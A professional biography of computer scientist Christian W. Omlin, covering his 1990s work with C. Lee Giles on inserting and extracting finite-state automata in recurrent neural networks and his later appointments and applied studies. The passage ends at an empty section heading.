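# Christian W. Omlin: a professional biography

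## Training in Zurich, Troy and Princeton, 1987 to 1995

Christian W. Omlin is a computer scientist who works on neural networks, which learn a task by adjusting many numerical weights. He has been a professor at the University of Agder (UiA) in Norway since 2018. In the 1990s he and the American computer scientist C. Lee Giles developed ways to extract explicit rules from trained networks and to build known rules into them. The term "explainable AI", which refers to methods that let people understand why an AI system produced a given output, was not yet common. On his UiA staff page, *Christian Walter Peter Omlin*, he describes his early research as work on the theoretical foundations of knowledge representation in recurrent neural networks, and he sees interest in the subject reviving in cognitive science, neuroscience and explainable AI.

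Omlin's CV starts in 1987. That year he received an M.Eng. from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, worked as a software engineer at Hasler AG (Ascom), a telecommunications firm in Berne, and moved to Troy, New York, as a graduate assistant at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. He held the assistantship until 1991. He was then a visiting scientist until 1996 at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, New Jersey, a laboratory of the Japanese electronics company NEC. Rensselaer awarded him the Ph.D. in 1995, so he finished the degree while working in Princeton.

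### A doctorate at two addresses

Omlin's papers from these years show that his research at NEC and his research for the degree were, at least in large part, the same. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) lists two affiliations for Omlin, NEC first and the Rensselaer computer science department second, and two for Giles, NEC and the University of Maryland. The Rensselaer department issued the work as its Technical Report 94-3. *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1994), a Maryland technical report, lists the same four affiliations. It cites "Omlin, 1995", evidently the dissertation, for the proofs of its auxiliary lemmas.

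Giles co-authored all eleven of the selected works on Omlin's CV dated 1992 to 1994, which suggests that he was Omlin's closest collaborator. Omlin's formal thesis adviser, however, was Edwin H. Rogers, according to the entry *Christian W. Omlin* in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public database of doctorates and their supervisors. The database takes corrections and additions from its readers, so it is weaker evidence than a signed title page would be, but no other record contradicts it.

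Omlin's thesis is titled *Symbolic information in recurrent neural networks: Issues of representation and training*. Rensselaer's library dates it December 1994 and files it under the School of Science. His CV gives a different year, probably only because he submitted the text in December and received the degree a few months later. All his work of the decade deals with the two problems in the subtitle, which are how a network can hold a symbolic rule in its weights and how knowledge of such a rule can help in training.

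### Recurrent networks and finite-state automata

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its internal state back in at each step, so what it computes at the tenth item can depend on the first. In his thesis abstract, Omlin singles out this ability to store information for indefinite periods and names stock markets, speech and physical systems as things such networks could model.

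Stock prices and speech are awkward material, though, for anyone who wants to know what a network has learned, because nobody has the true rule to compare it with. Omlin and Giles worked with strings of symbols from artificial languages instead, where the rule is known exactly. The rule takes the form of a finite-state automaton: a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads symbols and accepts or rejects the whole string. To specify one, a person has to write down five things:

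- the alphabet of input symbols;
- the set of states;
- the state in which the machine starts;
- the accepting states;
- a transition function, which gives the next state for every pair of current state and input symbol.

The automata in this work are deterministic, so each pair of state and input symbol has exactly one next state. A regular language is the set of strings that such an automaton accepts. Regular languages form the smallest class in the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the power of the grammar needed to generate them.

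A small example is the automaton that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", since an empty string has no 1s, and "even" is also its only accepting state. Its transition function has four entries:

| Current state | Symbol read | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | even |
| even | 1 | odd |
| odd | 0 | odd |
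| odd | 1 | even |

On the string 1011, the machine moves from "even" to "odd" on the first 1, stays there for the 0, returns to "even" on the second 1 and ends in "odd", so it rejects. This task, called parity, needs only one bit of memory, but the machine must carry that bit correctly through the entire string because a single mistake reverses the answer.

The networks that Omlin and Giles used for such tasks were second-order recurrent networks. At each step, every neuron in the network takes a new value by this rule:

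S_j(t+1) = g( Σ_{k,l} W_jkl S_k(t) I_l(t) + b_j )

Here S_j(t+1) is the value of state neuron j after the network has read the symbol at step t, and S_k(t) is the value of state neuron k before it. I_l(t) is the value of input neuron l. Each symbol of the alphabet has its own input neuron, which has the value 1 when that symbol is the current one and 0 otherwise. W_jkl is the weight that links state neuron k and input symbol l to state neuron j, and the sum runs over all pairs of k and l. The term b_j is a constant bias for neuron j, and g is the sigmoid function, g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network accepts a string if the value of one designated output neuron exceeds 0.5 at the end of the string.

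"Second-order" refers to the product S_k(t) I_l(t). Since all input neurons but one are at 0, most terms of the sum vanish at any given step, and the remaining terms all belong to the current symbol. Each symbol therefore has its own table of weights and its own set of state transitions. In a first-order network, the neuron adds separate contributions from the state and the input. A 1 would then push the "odd" neuron by the same amount whatever the current state, whereas parity requires a push upwards from "even" and downwards from "odd". First-order networks can get round this with extra neurons. Omlin and Giles, reviewing a first-order method by Paolo Frasconi and colleagues, note that it begins by rewriting the automaton as an equivalent one with more states. The second-order product corresponds directly to an entry in the transition function, which gives the next state for a given state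 and symbol.

### Why the rule is hard to see

Training starts from strings labelled "accept" or "reject". After the network processes a string, the training program compares the final output with the label and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network may classify every training string correctly, and many new ones too. It has then learned something that behaves like the automaton, but inspecting the network does not reveal a table of transitions.

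A parity network with four state neurons illustrates the difficulty. It has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 weights and four biases, so 36 numbers replace a table with four lines. Training does not force the network to reserve one neuron for "even" and one for "odd", because the error depends only on the final output. "Odd" may correspond to one pattern of values across all four neurons, or to several patterns that have the same effect. The weights are not unique either. Renumbering the neurons gives a different list of numbers with identical behaviour, and two training runs from different random starting points will usually end with weights that look unrelated.

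Huynh (2012), in *Extracting Symbolic Representations Learned by Neural Networks*, a doctoral dissertation at Maryland, describes the usual product of training as "opaque matrices of floating point numbers". He judged that attempts to turn them into something readable had still produced very limited results, partly because the extracted sets of rules could be so large. Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, are a little more hopeful. They recall that until recently researchers had regarded neural networks as black boxes, and point to a number of algorithms that had since appeared for extracting symbolic knowledge from them.

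A computer can quickly test a network on all 2,047 strings of 0s and 1s with ten or fewer symbols, including the empty string, without examining the network's weights. But a perfect score does not show how the network will handle longer strings, and Omlin and Giles observed that trained networks performed worse as the test strings got longer. An explicit automaton would specify the rule for strings of every length, so they looked for procedures to extract one from a trained network and, later, for a proof that a network could represent one reliably.

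### Training with hints

Omlin's first papers with Giles date from 1992, and two of the three on his CV from that year deal with the opposite direction, from rule to network. If a person already knows part of the automaton, it seems wasteful to make the network discover that part from examples. Such prior knowledge was called a "hint". *Including Hints in Training Neural Nets*, a paper on networks that sort patterns into classes, traces the idea to Yaser Abu-Mostafa's 1990 work and explains that a hint speeds up learning by reducing the number of possible solutions. In that paper the hint was the smallest Hamming distance between the patterns, which is the smallest number of positions in which any two of them differ.

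In *Training Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hints*, Omlin and Giles (1992) gave the word "hint" a more specific meaning. Each hint was a transition of the automaton, one line from a table like the one for parity. They put the hints into the network before training by setting the corresponding weights. They called this straightforward in a second-order network, and the reason is clear from the update rule.

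They give the full algorithm in their later paper on constructing automata, where they say they had used it to encode partial knowledge. Each automaton state gets its own neuron. To insert the transition "from state k, on symbol l, go to state j", they set W_jkl to a large positive number H, which switches on the neuron for the new state, and W_kkl to −H, which switches off the neuron for the old one. If the transition leads back to the same state, W_kkl is +H instead. A third weight, on the output neuron, is +H if the new state is an accepting state and −H if it is not. All biases are −H/2, which keeps each neuron's output low when no input raises it.

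With H = 8, the line "even, 1, odd" of the parity table works out as follows. At the start, the "even" neuron has the value 1 and the "odd" neuron 0. When the network reads a 1, the "odd" neuron receives 8 × 1 − 4 = 4, and g(4) is about 0.98. The "even" neuron receives −8 × 1 − 4 = −12, and g(−12) is practically zero. The network has moved from "even" to "odd", and in this case a reader can see why from the weights.

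A hint covers only some of the automaton's transitions. For example, an automaton with ten states and two symbols has twenty transitions, and a network with eleven state neurons, one of them for output, has 242 weights. Inserting one transition fixes at most three weights, and inserting five fixes at most fifteen. The network then has to learn the rest from example strings. Omlin and Giles considered it an advantage that the method set so few weights, because the others stayed free to adapt.

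They tried this on regular languages, and found in simulation that even weak hints seemed to cut training time roughly tenfold. In *Inserting rules into recurrent neural networks*, a companion paper for a signal-processing workshop in Denmark, Giles and Omlin (1992) again trained networks to learn simple grammars from example strings, this time varying the amount of partial knowledge. They reported that training time improved by "orders of magnitude" even when they inserted only a small fraction of the transitions. The networks with hints also appeared to generalize to new strings as well as networks without them.

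How the gain depends on the size of the hint is less clear. Omlin and Giles later wrote in the construction paper that the improvement had been "proportional" to the amount of prior knowledge, using quotation marks around the word themselves. Strict proportionality would be hard to reconcile with the earlier result, since a small fraction of the transitions should then have produced only a small fraction of the gain. More knowledge probably helped more, but the first few transitions already helped a great deal. One plausible reason is that they give the network clearly separated states to start from, which it would otherwise have to form by trial and error.

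The networks did learn faster, but the conditions were favourable. The grammars were simple, and the experimenters knew the whole automaton before they chose which part to reveal. Somebody modelling speech or a stock market would seldom be certain of even one transition to insert. Omlin and Giles knew that prior knowledge outside such experiments could be wrong as well as incomplete. This gave them another reason to program few weights, because a network with most of its weights free can more easily correct a wrong hint during training.

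## Reading rules out of recurrent networks and building them in, 1992 to 1999

In Omlin's remaining 1992 paper, *Heuristics for the Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, he, Giles and Miller extracted rules from networks that had learned a regular language from a small set of example strings. They found a correlation between how well a network generalized and the rules they extracted from it. Omlin and Giles published the method in the journal *Neural Networks* in 1996 as *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*. That paper has 268 citations, the most of any work on Omlin's UiA page.

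### Extracting an automaton

The method assumes that the states of a trained network fall into clusters, and that each cluster corresponds to a state of an automaton. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Giles and other colleagues first proposed this approach in 1991, so the idea is older than Omlin's part in it. For a network with N state neurons, the procedure is:

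1. Choose a whole number q and divide the range of each state neuron, from 0 to 1, into q intervals. This cuts the space of possible network states into q^N cells.
2. Put the network in its initial state. The cell that contains this state becomes the start state of the automaton.
3. From there, feed the network each symbol of the alphabet separately and note which cell it enters. A cell that has not come up before becomes a new automaton state. Each symbol also gives one transition, from the old cell to the cell just entered.
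4. Do the same from every new state until no new cells appear. A state is accepting if the output neuron is above 0.5 there.
5. Minimize the automaton by merging any states that no further input could tell apart.
6. Repeat with other values of q, discard every automaton that misclassifies a training string, and choose among the rest.

The parity network from the previous section, with H = 8, is a convenient test because its automaton is known. It has three state neurons (output, "even" and "odd"), so q = 2 gives eight cells. The network starts with the values 1, 1 and 0, in the cell high-high-low. A 0 leaves it in that cell. A 1 moves it to values of about 0, 0 and 0.98, in the cell low-low-high, which becomes the second automaton state. From there, a 0 leaves it in the same cell and a 1 returns it to the first. The search ends after visiting two of the eight cells, and the four transitions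 it recorded are the four lines of the parity table.

Networks trained on examples are rarely this tidy. If the patterns for "odd" lie in different cells, the search records several states where one would do. Minimization merges these states because they all give the same result for every continuation of the string.

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* describes the early attempts as highly successful at recovering automata from networks trained on artificial regular languages, such as the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages from 1982. It also cites Casey's 1996 proof that a recurrent network must organize its state space to correspond with the automaton if it robustly learns a regular language. This gives the clustering assumption some support, though a network that is right only on short strings has not learned the language robustly.

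### Inserting and correcting rules

Omlin and Giles had inserted partial rules to speed up training, and they used the same encoding to correct incorrect rules. The experimenter inserts the rules, trains the network on labelled strings and extracts an automaton to see which rules have changed. Omlin's UiA page lists a 1993 conference paper on this "rule refinement" and a 1996 journal article on "rule revision".

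Suppose someone enters the line "odd, 1, odd" in the parity table by mistake. The network then stays in "odd" on the second 1 of 11 and rejects the string, which is labeled "accept". Training reduces the error by changing the weights that represent the false transition.

A large H holds the inserted rules firmly but makes them harder to correct, because training adjusts weights in proportion to the slope of the sigmoid function. That slope is 0.25 at the midpoint and only about 0.018 at g(4), the value an active neuron takes when H = 8. Weights that don't encode rules start at small random values between −W and W, which act as noise on the inserted automaton. Omlin and Giles calculated how large W can be before this noise destroys the encoding. This limit rises with H and falls as the network gets larger, because a larger network has more random weights.

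### The encoding proof

If a person inserts all the transitions instead of a few, the network needs no training. In their paper on constructing automata, published in the *Journal of the ACM* in 1996, Omlin and Giles proved that such a network behaves exactly like the automaton on strings of every length if H is large enough.

With the same weights of +H and −H and biases of −H/2 as for hints, the update rule for each neuron simplifies to

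h(x) = 1/(1 + e^(H(1 − 2x)/2))

where x is the sum of the values that reach the neuron through weights of +H, minus the values that reach it through weights of −H. In the ideal case, the only input to the next neuron is the value of the currently active one. The active value then goes through the sequence 1, h(1), h(h(1)) and so on, one step for each symbol, and the question is where this sequence ends.

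The answer depends on the fixed points of h, the values that h maps to themselves. One of them is always 0.5, where the curve has a slope of H/4. If H is below 4, the slope is less than 1 and there are no other fixed points, so the sequence approaches 0.5 from any starting value and the difference between active and inactive disappears. If H is above 4, the fixed point at 0.5 becomes unstable and two stable ones appear at equal distances on either side of it, so high values stay high and low values stay low. For H = 8, the stable points are at about 0.02 and 0.98.

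The parity network shows both outcomes on a run of 1s. Every 1 passes activity from one of the two neurons to the other. If the active neuron has the value a and the other has the value b, the neuron that takes over receives g(H(a − b) − H/2). From a = 1 and b = 0, this gives:

| Number of 1s read | Active neuron, H = 8 | Active neuron, H = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
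| 3 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

With H = 8 the value settles at 0.979, however long the string is. With H = 3 it is 0.498 after six 1s. The output neuron has the same value, just under the threshold of 0.5, so the network wrongly rejects 111111, which has an even number of 1s. The values keep falling until both neurons are near 0.18 and the state is lost. They fall below 0.5 because the neuron that takes over also has a small value of its own, which the weight of −H subtracts. In the Rensselaer version of the paper, Omlin and Giles noted that a network with H of 4 or less makes mistakes only on strings that it should accept. The parity network fits this, since it still correctly rejects odd runs of 1s.

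Parity is an easy case because only one state leads to each state on a given symbol. In other automata, many states may lead to the same one, and all their neurons have weights of +H to the neuron for that state. Inactive neurons have outputs close to zero but not exactly zero. Fifty outputs of 0.02 add up to 1, which is as strong as the signal from an active neuron, and could switch on a neuron that should be off.

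Omlin and Giles dealt with this by assuming the worst, namely that every neuron receives leftovers from all n state neurons. The low values start at 0 and can then rise no faster than the sequence f(t+1) = h(n f(t)). The high values start at 1 and can fall no faster than g(t+1) = h(g(t) − f(t)). If H is large enough, both sequences level off, f at a low limit f⁻ and g at a high limit g⁺. Each sequence also has an unstable fixed point, f⁰ or g⁰, which separates values that return to the low limit from values that go to the high one. The states remain stable if

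n f⁻ < 1/2 + f⁰/H and g⁺ > 1/2 + f⁻ + g⁰/H.

The leftovers must add up to no more than about half a genuine signal, and a genuine signal must still exceed half strength after the subtraction. By induction, the limits bound the values at every step, so they hold for strings of any length. The required H depends on the number of leftovers. At H = 8, the low sequence levels off for n = 2, but for n = 4 it rises to a high value and the guarantee fails. Omlin and Giles therefore also proved a less demanding version, which replaces n in the sequences with the largest number of states that lead to any one state on the same symbol.

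For an automaton with n states and m symbols, the second-order network has n + 1 state neurons, m input neurons and at most 3mn non-zero weights. The parity network needs ten non-zero weights out of a possible eighteen. The first-order construction by Frasconi and colleagues has upper bounds of 2mn − m + 3n neurons and m(n² + m + 5n − 5) + 6n weights. For an automaton with 100 states and two symbols, those bounds are 698 neurons and 21,594 weights, compared with 101 state neurons and at most 600 non-zero weights in the second-order network.

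The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but Omlin and Giles explicitly made no claim that training would find them. A network that has learned from examples may therefore still lose its state on long strings.

### Large automata and fuzzy automata

In their paper on large automata, Omlin and Giles tested the construction on randomly generated automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states. They raised H from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1 and gave each network 1,000 random strings of length 10, 100 and 1,000. On the longest strings, the three networks made no mistakes once H exceeded 6.0, 6.2 and 6.1 respectively. The theoretical worst-case requirement for the network with 100 states was 13.8.

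They attributed the gap to how they had generated the automata. In a large random automaton, a state has on average only one incoming transition per symbol, so leftovers rarely accumulate. To provoke the worst case, they took ten automata with 100 states each and redirected more and more transitions to a single state. The H required for correct classification rose, as predicted, until about three quarters of the states led there, then fell because the automaton had become degenerate. They also proved that H must grow without limit as the number of states goes to infinity, since the output neuron receives leftovers from every state. The value of about 6 therefore applies to typical automata of up to 1,000 states and can't safely be relied on for every automaton.

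With K. K. Thornber, Omlin and Giles extended the work to fuzzy automata, in which a string can belong to a language to a degree between 0 and 1. Such an automaton could grade a signal as "rather unstable", whereas an ordinary automaton must accept or reject it. If the number of possible degrees is finite, the fuzzy automaton can be rewritten as a deterministic one whose states are labelled with a degree instead of "accept" or "reject". The encoding with +H and −H then applies to its transitions. The main article, *Fuzzy Finite State Automata can be Deterministically Encoded into Recurrent Neural Networks*, appeared in 1998, and the three published a survey on the equivalence of automata, recurrent networks and fuzzy systems in 1999. Omlin's UiA page lists both.

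### Objections and later methods

Extraction has weaknesses that the encoding proof does not address, including the number of possible cells. A network with eleven state neurons has 2,048 cells for q = 2, 177,147 for q = 3 and almost 49 million for q = 5. The search records only the cells that the network enters, which are usually far fewer, but nobody can be sure of that in advance.

A small q keeps the number of cells down but can produce a wrong automaton. Suppose a network represents "even" by a value of 0.6 in some neuron and "odd" by 0.9, with no other difference. For q = 2, both values fall into the upper interval, so the search treats them as one state, and the resulting single-state automaton gives every string the same answer. The check against the training strings would catch an error this large, but a subtler one can go undetected if no training string depends on the lost distinction.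 The user also fixes the division before the search begins, so the procedure cannot refine a cell that is too coarse.

Omlin came to share these doubts. In 2004, he and Vahed wrote that cluster analysis was so computationally demanding that researchers had been forced to limit either the number of clusters or the part of the state space they explored. As a result, an extracted automaton might not match the network even on the training set. Vahed and Omlin instead used a symbolic learning algorithm, which ignores the network's internal state and infers an automaton in polynomial time from which strings the network accepts.

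Parity shows why this is possible. The strings 1 and 10 get the same answer whatever symbols follow, so a learner can assign them to one state without any information about the neurons. The method therefore doesn't depend on the number of neurons or require a sufficiently fine grid. Vahed and Omlin claimed only that it had "the potential" to increase fidelity. That was prudent, because the inferred automaton depends on which strings the network was tested on, and it may not capture different behavior on longer ones.

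Giles returned to the older approach with a new group. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained second-order networks on the Tomita grammars and found that they could extract rules stably. In some cases the rules classified strings better than the networks they came from. This is expected on long strings, because a network's values drift, unlike an automaton's states. These results weaken the objection about coarse divisions for small languages, but cannot settle it for large ones. Their follow-up, *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), covered newer and more complicated types of recurrent network and found that for most of them extraction became less successful as the grammar became more complex.

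Research on extraction is still active, and *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (2026) cites Omlin and Giles's 1996 work as part of several decades of such research. Many newer methods build on L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm. The algorithm checks whether particular strings belong to the language, constructs a candidate automaton and revises it whenever it receives a counterexample. Like Vahed and Omlin's method, it needs only the network's outputs, but it selects which strings to test.

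Other recent work still links network states to automaton states but drops the fixed grid. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* clusters the network states, takes the most common transition for each symbol and splits a state where the transitions conflict. This is meant to produce a working transducer, an automaton that produces an output string, whereas the earlier studies were meant to explain the network. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that learn parity, and gives two input sequences the same automaton state if they lead to the same internal values.

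The original procedure also requires an alphabet small enough that every symbol can be tried from every state, which rules out inputs such as floating-point sensor readings. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses a type of automaton that can handle very large or infinite alphabets, although its comparison with the best existing method again uses the Tomita grammars. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses tree automata, which read branching structures instead of strings.

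The encoding proof has had a less even reception. In 1996, Omlin and Giles proved that a recurrent network can agree exactly with a deterministic automaton on strings of every length. Yet *A Constructive Framework for Nondeterministic Automata via Time-Shared, Depth-Unrolled Feedforward Networks* (2025) describes early recurrent networks as attempts to "approximate" deterministic automata, and presents its own results as the first formal bridge between automata theory and deep learning. Its construction differs from Omlin and Giles's because it uses networks without recurrence to encode nondeterministic automata, in which a state and symbol can have several next states.

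### Consultancy in Troy, 1996 to 1998

Omlin left the NEC Research Institute in 1996, the year four of his journal articles with Giles appeared. He returned to Troy and worked until 1998 as owner and consultant of Adaptive Computing Technologies. His CV on the UiA page lists the firm's name and location but no clients or projects. He continued to publish with Giles and Thornber during this time, and their article on fuzzy automata came out in 1998.

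## Posts in South Africa, Fiji and Cyprus, 1998 to 2018

In 1998 Omlin left Troy to become a senior lecturer at Stellenbosch University, near Cape Town. Over the next twenty years he had two periods in South Africa, from 1998 to 2004 and again from 2012, with posts in Fiji and Cyprus between them. The CV on his UiA page gives these appointments:

| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | Senior lecturer | Stellenbosch University |
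| 2001–2004 | Professor | University of the Western Cape |
| 2003–2006 | Extraordinary professor | University of the Western Cape |
| 2004 | Visiting professor | Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Lugano |
| 2004–2007 | Professor | University of the South Pacific, Fiji |
| 2007 | Visiting research professor | University of the Western Cape |
| 2007–2012 | Professor | Middle East Technical University, Cyprus |
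| 2012–2014 | Professor and head of computer science | University of the Witwatersrand, Johannesburg |
| 2015–2016 | Professor | University of South Africa (Unisa) |
| from 2016 | Thesis supervisor | Unisa |
| from 2022 | Honorary professor | Unisa |

For the two years before he moved to Norway in September 2018, the CV lists only the supervisory role at Unisa. The CV is also the only source for the posts in Lugano, Cyprus and Johannesburg and for the Unisa titles. Theses and papers from the time support its account of the posts at Western Cape and in Fiji.

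### A research centre, a consortium and a building

At Western Cape, Omlin was deputy chairperson of computer science and led the information technology part of a national research programme for historically black universities. From 2002 to 2004 he was founding director of the Telkom/Cisco Centre of Excellence for IP and Internet Computing.

Telkom, the South African telephone company, paired universities with equipment makers in a series of such centres. Rhodes University's *Rhodes' Telkom Centre of Excellence celebrates 15 years* dates the first to 1997 and gives their aims as training local engineers and helping Telkom solve technical problems. Before Omlin's centre opened, Western Cape's networking laboratory had already acquired Cisco equipment in 2001, according to ITWeb's *UWC lab implements Cisco networking solution from Spescom DataFusion* (2001). Jacob Whitehill's Western Cape master's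 thesis, *Automatic Real-Time Facial Expression Recognition for Signed Language Translation* (2006), acknowledges the centre as a source of funds, but only the CV names Omlin as its director.

In 2003 Omlin organized a consortium called "HearSEE: A Platform for Sign Language Interaction" under a government innovation fund. The CV is again the only source for the name and his role. However, Whitehill wrote his thesis under Omlin as part of a South African Sign Language project at Western Cape. The project aimed to build a hand-held device to translate between signed and spoken language. The University of the Western Cape's *Integration of Signed and Verbal Communication* describes a later stage of that project under James Connan. By then the project had produced a mobile-phone phrasebook that recognized whole signs made with the hands, but translation of free conversation remained a goal.

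In Fiji, Omlin led his department's part in designing and planning the Japan-Pacific ICT Centre. *JAPAN-PACIFIC ICT CENTER* (2010), by the Japanese aid agency JICA, does not name him, but its dates are consistent with his involvement. Fiji's government requested the centre in 1999, and Japanese teams carried out surveys in 2003, 2005, 2006 and 2009, two of them while he was there. Japan gave 2.2 billion yen for the first phase, and its ambassador opened the centre on 6 July 2010. According to the CV, it became operational in 2012, perhaps because of a later phase. When JICA evaluated the project afterwards, it found that the centre had broadly met its targets but rated the project's efficiency low because construction had taken much longer and cost more than planned.

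### From artificial languages to breast tissue

In South Africa, Omlin increasingly turned from artificial languages to data whose underlying rules were not fully known. His papers from 2000 to 2005 cover subjects such as handwritten signatures, seismic events in mines and fraud in mobile telephone networks. He also continued his earlier research, publishing a paper with Vahed on rule extraction in 2004.

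A 2003 article with Sean Snyders, *Inductive Bias in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, belongs to both lines of work. It applies rule insertion to magnetic resonance spectroscopy of breast tissue. The spectroscopy measures how atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field, and the peaks in the resulting spectrum indicate which chemical compounds the tissue contains. Cancer changes cell metabolism, so a spectrum may help distinguish a tumour from normal tissue.

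Examples are scarce in this field. *KBANNs and the Classification of ³¹P MRS of Malignant Mammary Tissues*, a separate study of the same kind of problem, had 26 spectra from normal and cancerous tissue. Many sets of weights would fit so few examples, and most would fail on new patients. A knowledge-based network therefore starts from simple rules supplied by experts. These rules determine the network's neurons and connections, and training then only has to refine the rules.

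Snyders and Omlin asked how strongly to insert the rules. The size of the programmed weights determines the strength of the inductive bias, which is a preference for some solutions over others before the network has seen any data. Choosing this strength involves the same trade-off as choosing H in the automaton networks. In a related paper on molecular biology, they describe a heuristic that calculates the strength from the network's architecture, the prior knowledge, the training data and the learning algorithm. They report that networks with this adaptive bias performed better than networks with a standard one.

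That result compares two ways of training and is little evidence of how useful either would be in a clinic. With only 26 spectra, a single error changes the accuracy by almost four percentage points. The more lasting contribution was to calculate the strength of the inserted rules for each problem.

### Recognizing movements of the face

Sign languages use the face as well as the hands. A facial expression can strengthen an adverb or distinguish two nouns, so a translation device has to recognize expressions in real time. Whitehill and Omlin used the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks expressions into "action units", small visible movements such as tightening the eyelids. In a preliminary check of 22 expressions from South African Sign Language, Whitehill found that no two had the same set of action units.

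The standard method at the time passed an image through a bank of Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a particular width and direction. A support vector machine, a type of classifier, then labelled an action unit as present or absent. The method was accurate but slow. With 40 filters, a patch of 24 by 24 pixels yields 23,040 numbers, many of them redundant.

In *Haar Features for FACS AU Recognition*, Whitehill and Omlin replaced both parts with a method that Paul Viola and Michael Jones had used to find faces in images. A Haar feature is the difference in average brightness between neighbouring rectangles. The computer first builds a table that holds, for each pixel, the sum of all pixels above it and to its left. It can then find the sum over a rectangle of any size from four entries in the table. An algorithm called Adaboost selects one feature per round. It picks the feature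 that best separates the training images, then gives more weight to the images that the feature misclassifies. The final decision is a weighted vote of the 500 features selected for each action unit.

Whitehill and Omlin used 580 images from the Cohn-Kanade database of facial expressions. They tested both methods on the eleven action units that occurred in at least 40 of these images, and never tested a classifier on a person whose images were used to train it. The new method averaged 92.35% accuracy and the standard one 91.41%. The new method was significantly better for three action units and significantly worse for one, with no significant difference for the other seven.

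The difference in speed was much larger:

| Step | Haar and Adaboost | Gabor and support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting features, 24 × 24 pixels | 0.11 ms | 8.8 ms |
| Extracting features, 64 × 64 pixels | 0.31 ms | 49.3 ms |
| Classifying one action unit | 0.02 ms | 21.17 ms (linear version) |

Video at 25 frames a second allows 40 milliseconds for each frame. On the 1.8 GHz Pentium used for these measurements, eleven linear support vector machines would have taken about 233 milliseconds for classification alone, while the new method could do the whole job in under 2 milliseconds.

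The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. If an action unit occurs in only 40 of 580 images, a program that always answers "absent" is right 93% of the time. Whitehill's thesis avoids this problem by using the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the action unit than to a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The comparison between the two methods is less misleading than the absolute numbers because both were tested on the same images. Whitehill and Omlin also located the eyes and mouth by hand, which a real-time device would have to do automatically.

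In the thesis, Whitehill then tested a prototype on video of South African Sign Language and called the recognition results unsatisfactory. The paper on Haar features nevertheless became one of Omlin's most cited works, with 243 citations listed on his UiA page, six more than the 1996 encoding proof.

### Detecting network intrusions

The third study was also about recurrent networks, but of a newer kind. In an ordinary recurrent network, the error signal used in training shrinks each time it passes back through the sigmoid function. With weights of 1 and the sigmoid's maximum slope of 0.25, about a millionth of the signal remains after ten steps. Ordinary recurrent networks therefore have great difficulty learning connections between distant events.

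Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory (LSTM) network in 1997 to solve this problem. Its memory cells update their state s by the rule

s(t) = f(t) s(t−1) + i(t) g(t)

where g(t) is the new input, i(t) is an "input gate" and f(t) is a "forget gate". The gates take values between 0 and 1, and the network learns when to open and close them. With f = 1 and i = 0, the cell keeps its value for any number of steps. The forget gate came from a 1999 report by the institute in Lugano that Omlin visited in 2004. He was already using LSTM networks by then, since his CV lists a 2003 paper with C. Tiflin on signature verification.

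Ralf Staudemeyer and Omlin applied the method to computer security in *Evaluating performance of long short-term memory recurrent neural networks on intrusion detection data* (2013). Their data came from the KDD Cup '99, a contest in which programs sorted records of network connections into normal traffic and four classes of attack. They treated the records as a time series so that the neural network could use earlier connections to classify the current one. They reported that it could learn all the attack classes in the training data, and that the area under the ROC curve was a good criterion for choosing among trained neural networks.

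The detailed test results are in a follow-up by Staudemeyer alone. Staudemeyer (2015), in *Applying long short-term memory recurrent neural networks to intrusion detection*, reported an accuracy of 93.82%, against 92.71% for the winner of the 1999 contest. His network classified 291,811 of the 311,029 test records correctly, 3,462 more than the winner. The shares of each class that the two programs recognized were:

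| Class | Test records | LSTM network | 1999 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 60,593 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Denial of service (overloading a computer) | 229,853 | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| Probe (searching for weak points) | 4,166 | 75.8% | 83.3% |
| User to root (a user gains full control) | 70 | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Remote to local (an outsider gains access) | 16,347 | 0.1% | 8.4% |

The lead came almost entirely from denial-of-service attacks, which make up three quarters of the test set. The network recognized about 5,200 more of them than the winner, but about 1,700 fewer probes and remote-to-local attacks. It identified only 13 of the 16,347 remote-to-local records. Staudemeyer's explanation is that a denial-of-service attack produces a long run of connections, which a network with memory can relate to each other, whereas a break-in usually leaves a single record.

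The results also call for caution because Staudemeyer tested the network after every round of training and reported the version with the lowest error on the test data, an advantage that the contestants of 1999 did not have. The data were also doubtful because they came from a simulated network, and critics had shown that some of its traffic varied far less than real traffic does. Staudemeyer acknowledged that most of the attacks were already out of date in 1998, but argued that the broad classes of attack remained valid. He called the work the first successful use of LSTM networks for intrusion detection. Researchers continued to build on the idea, and a 2025 article on an optimized LSTM model for the same task cites the 2013 paper.

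### Students and co-authors

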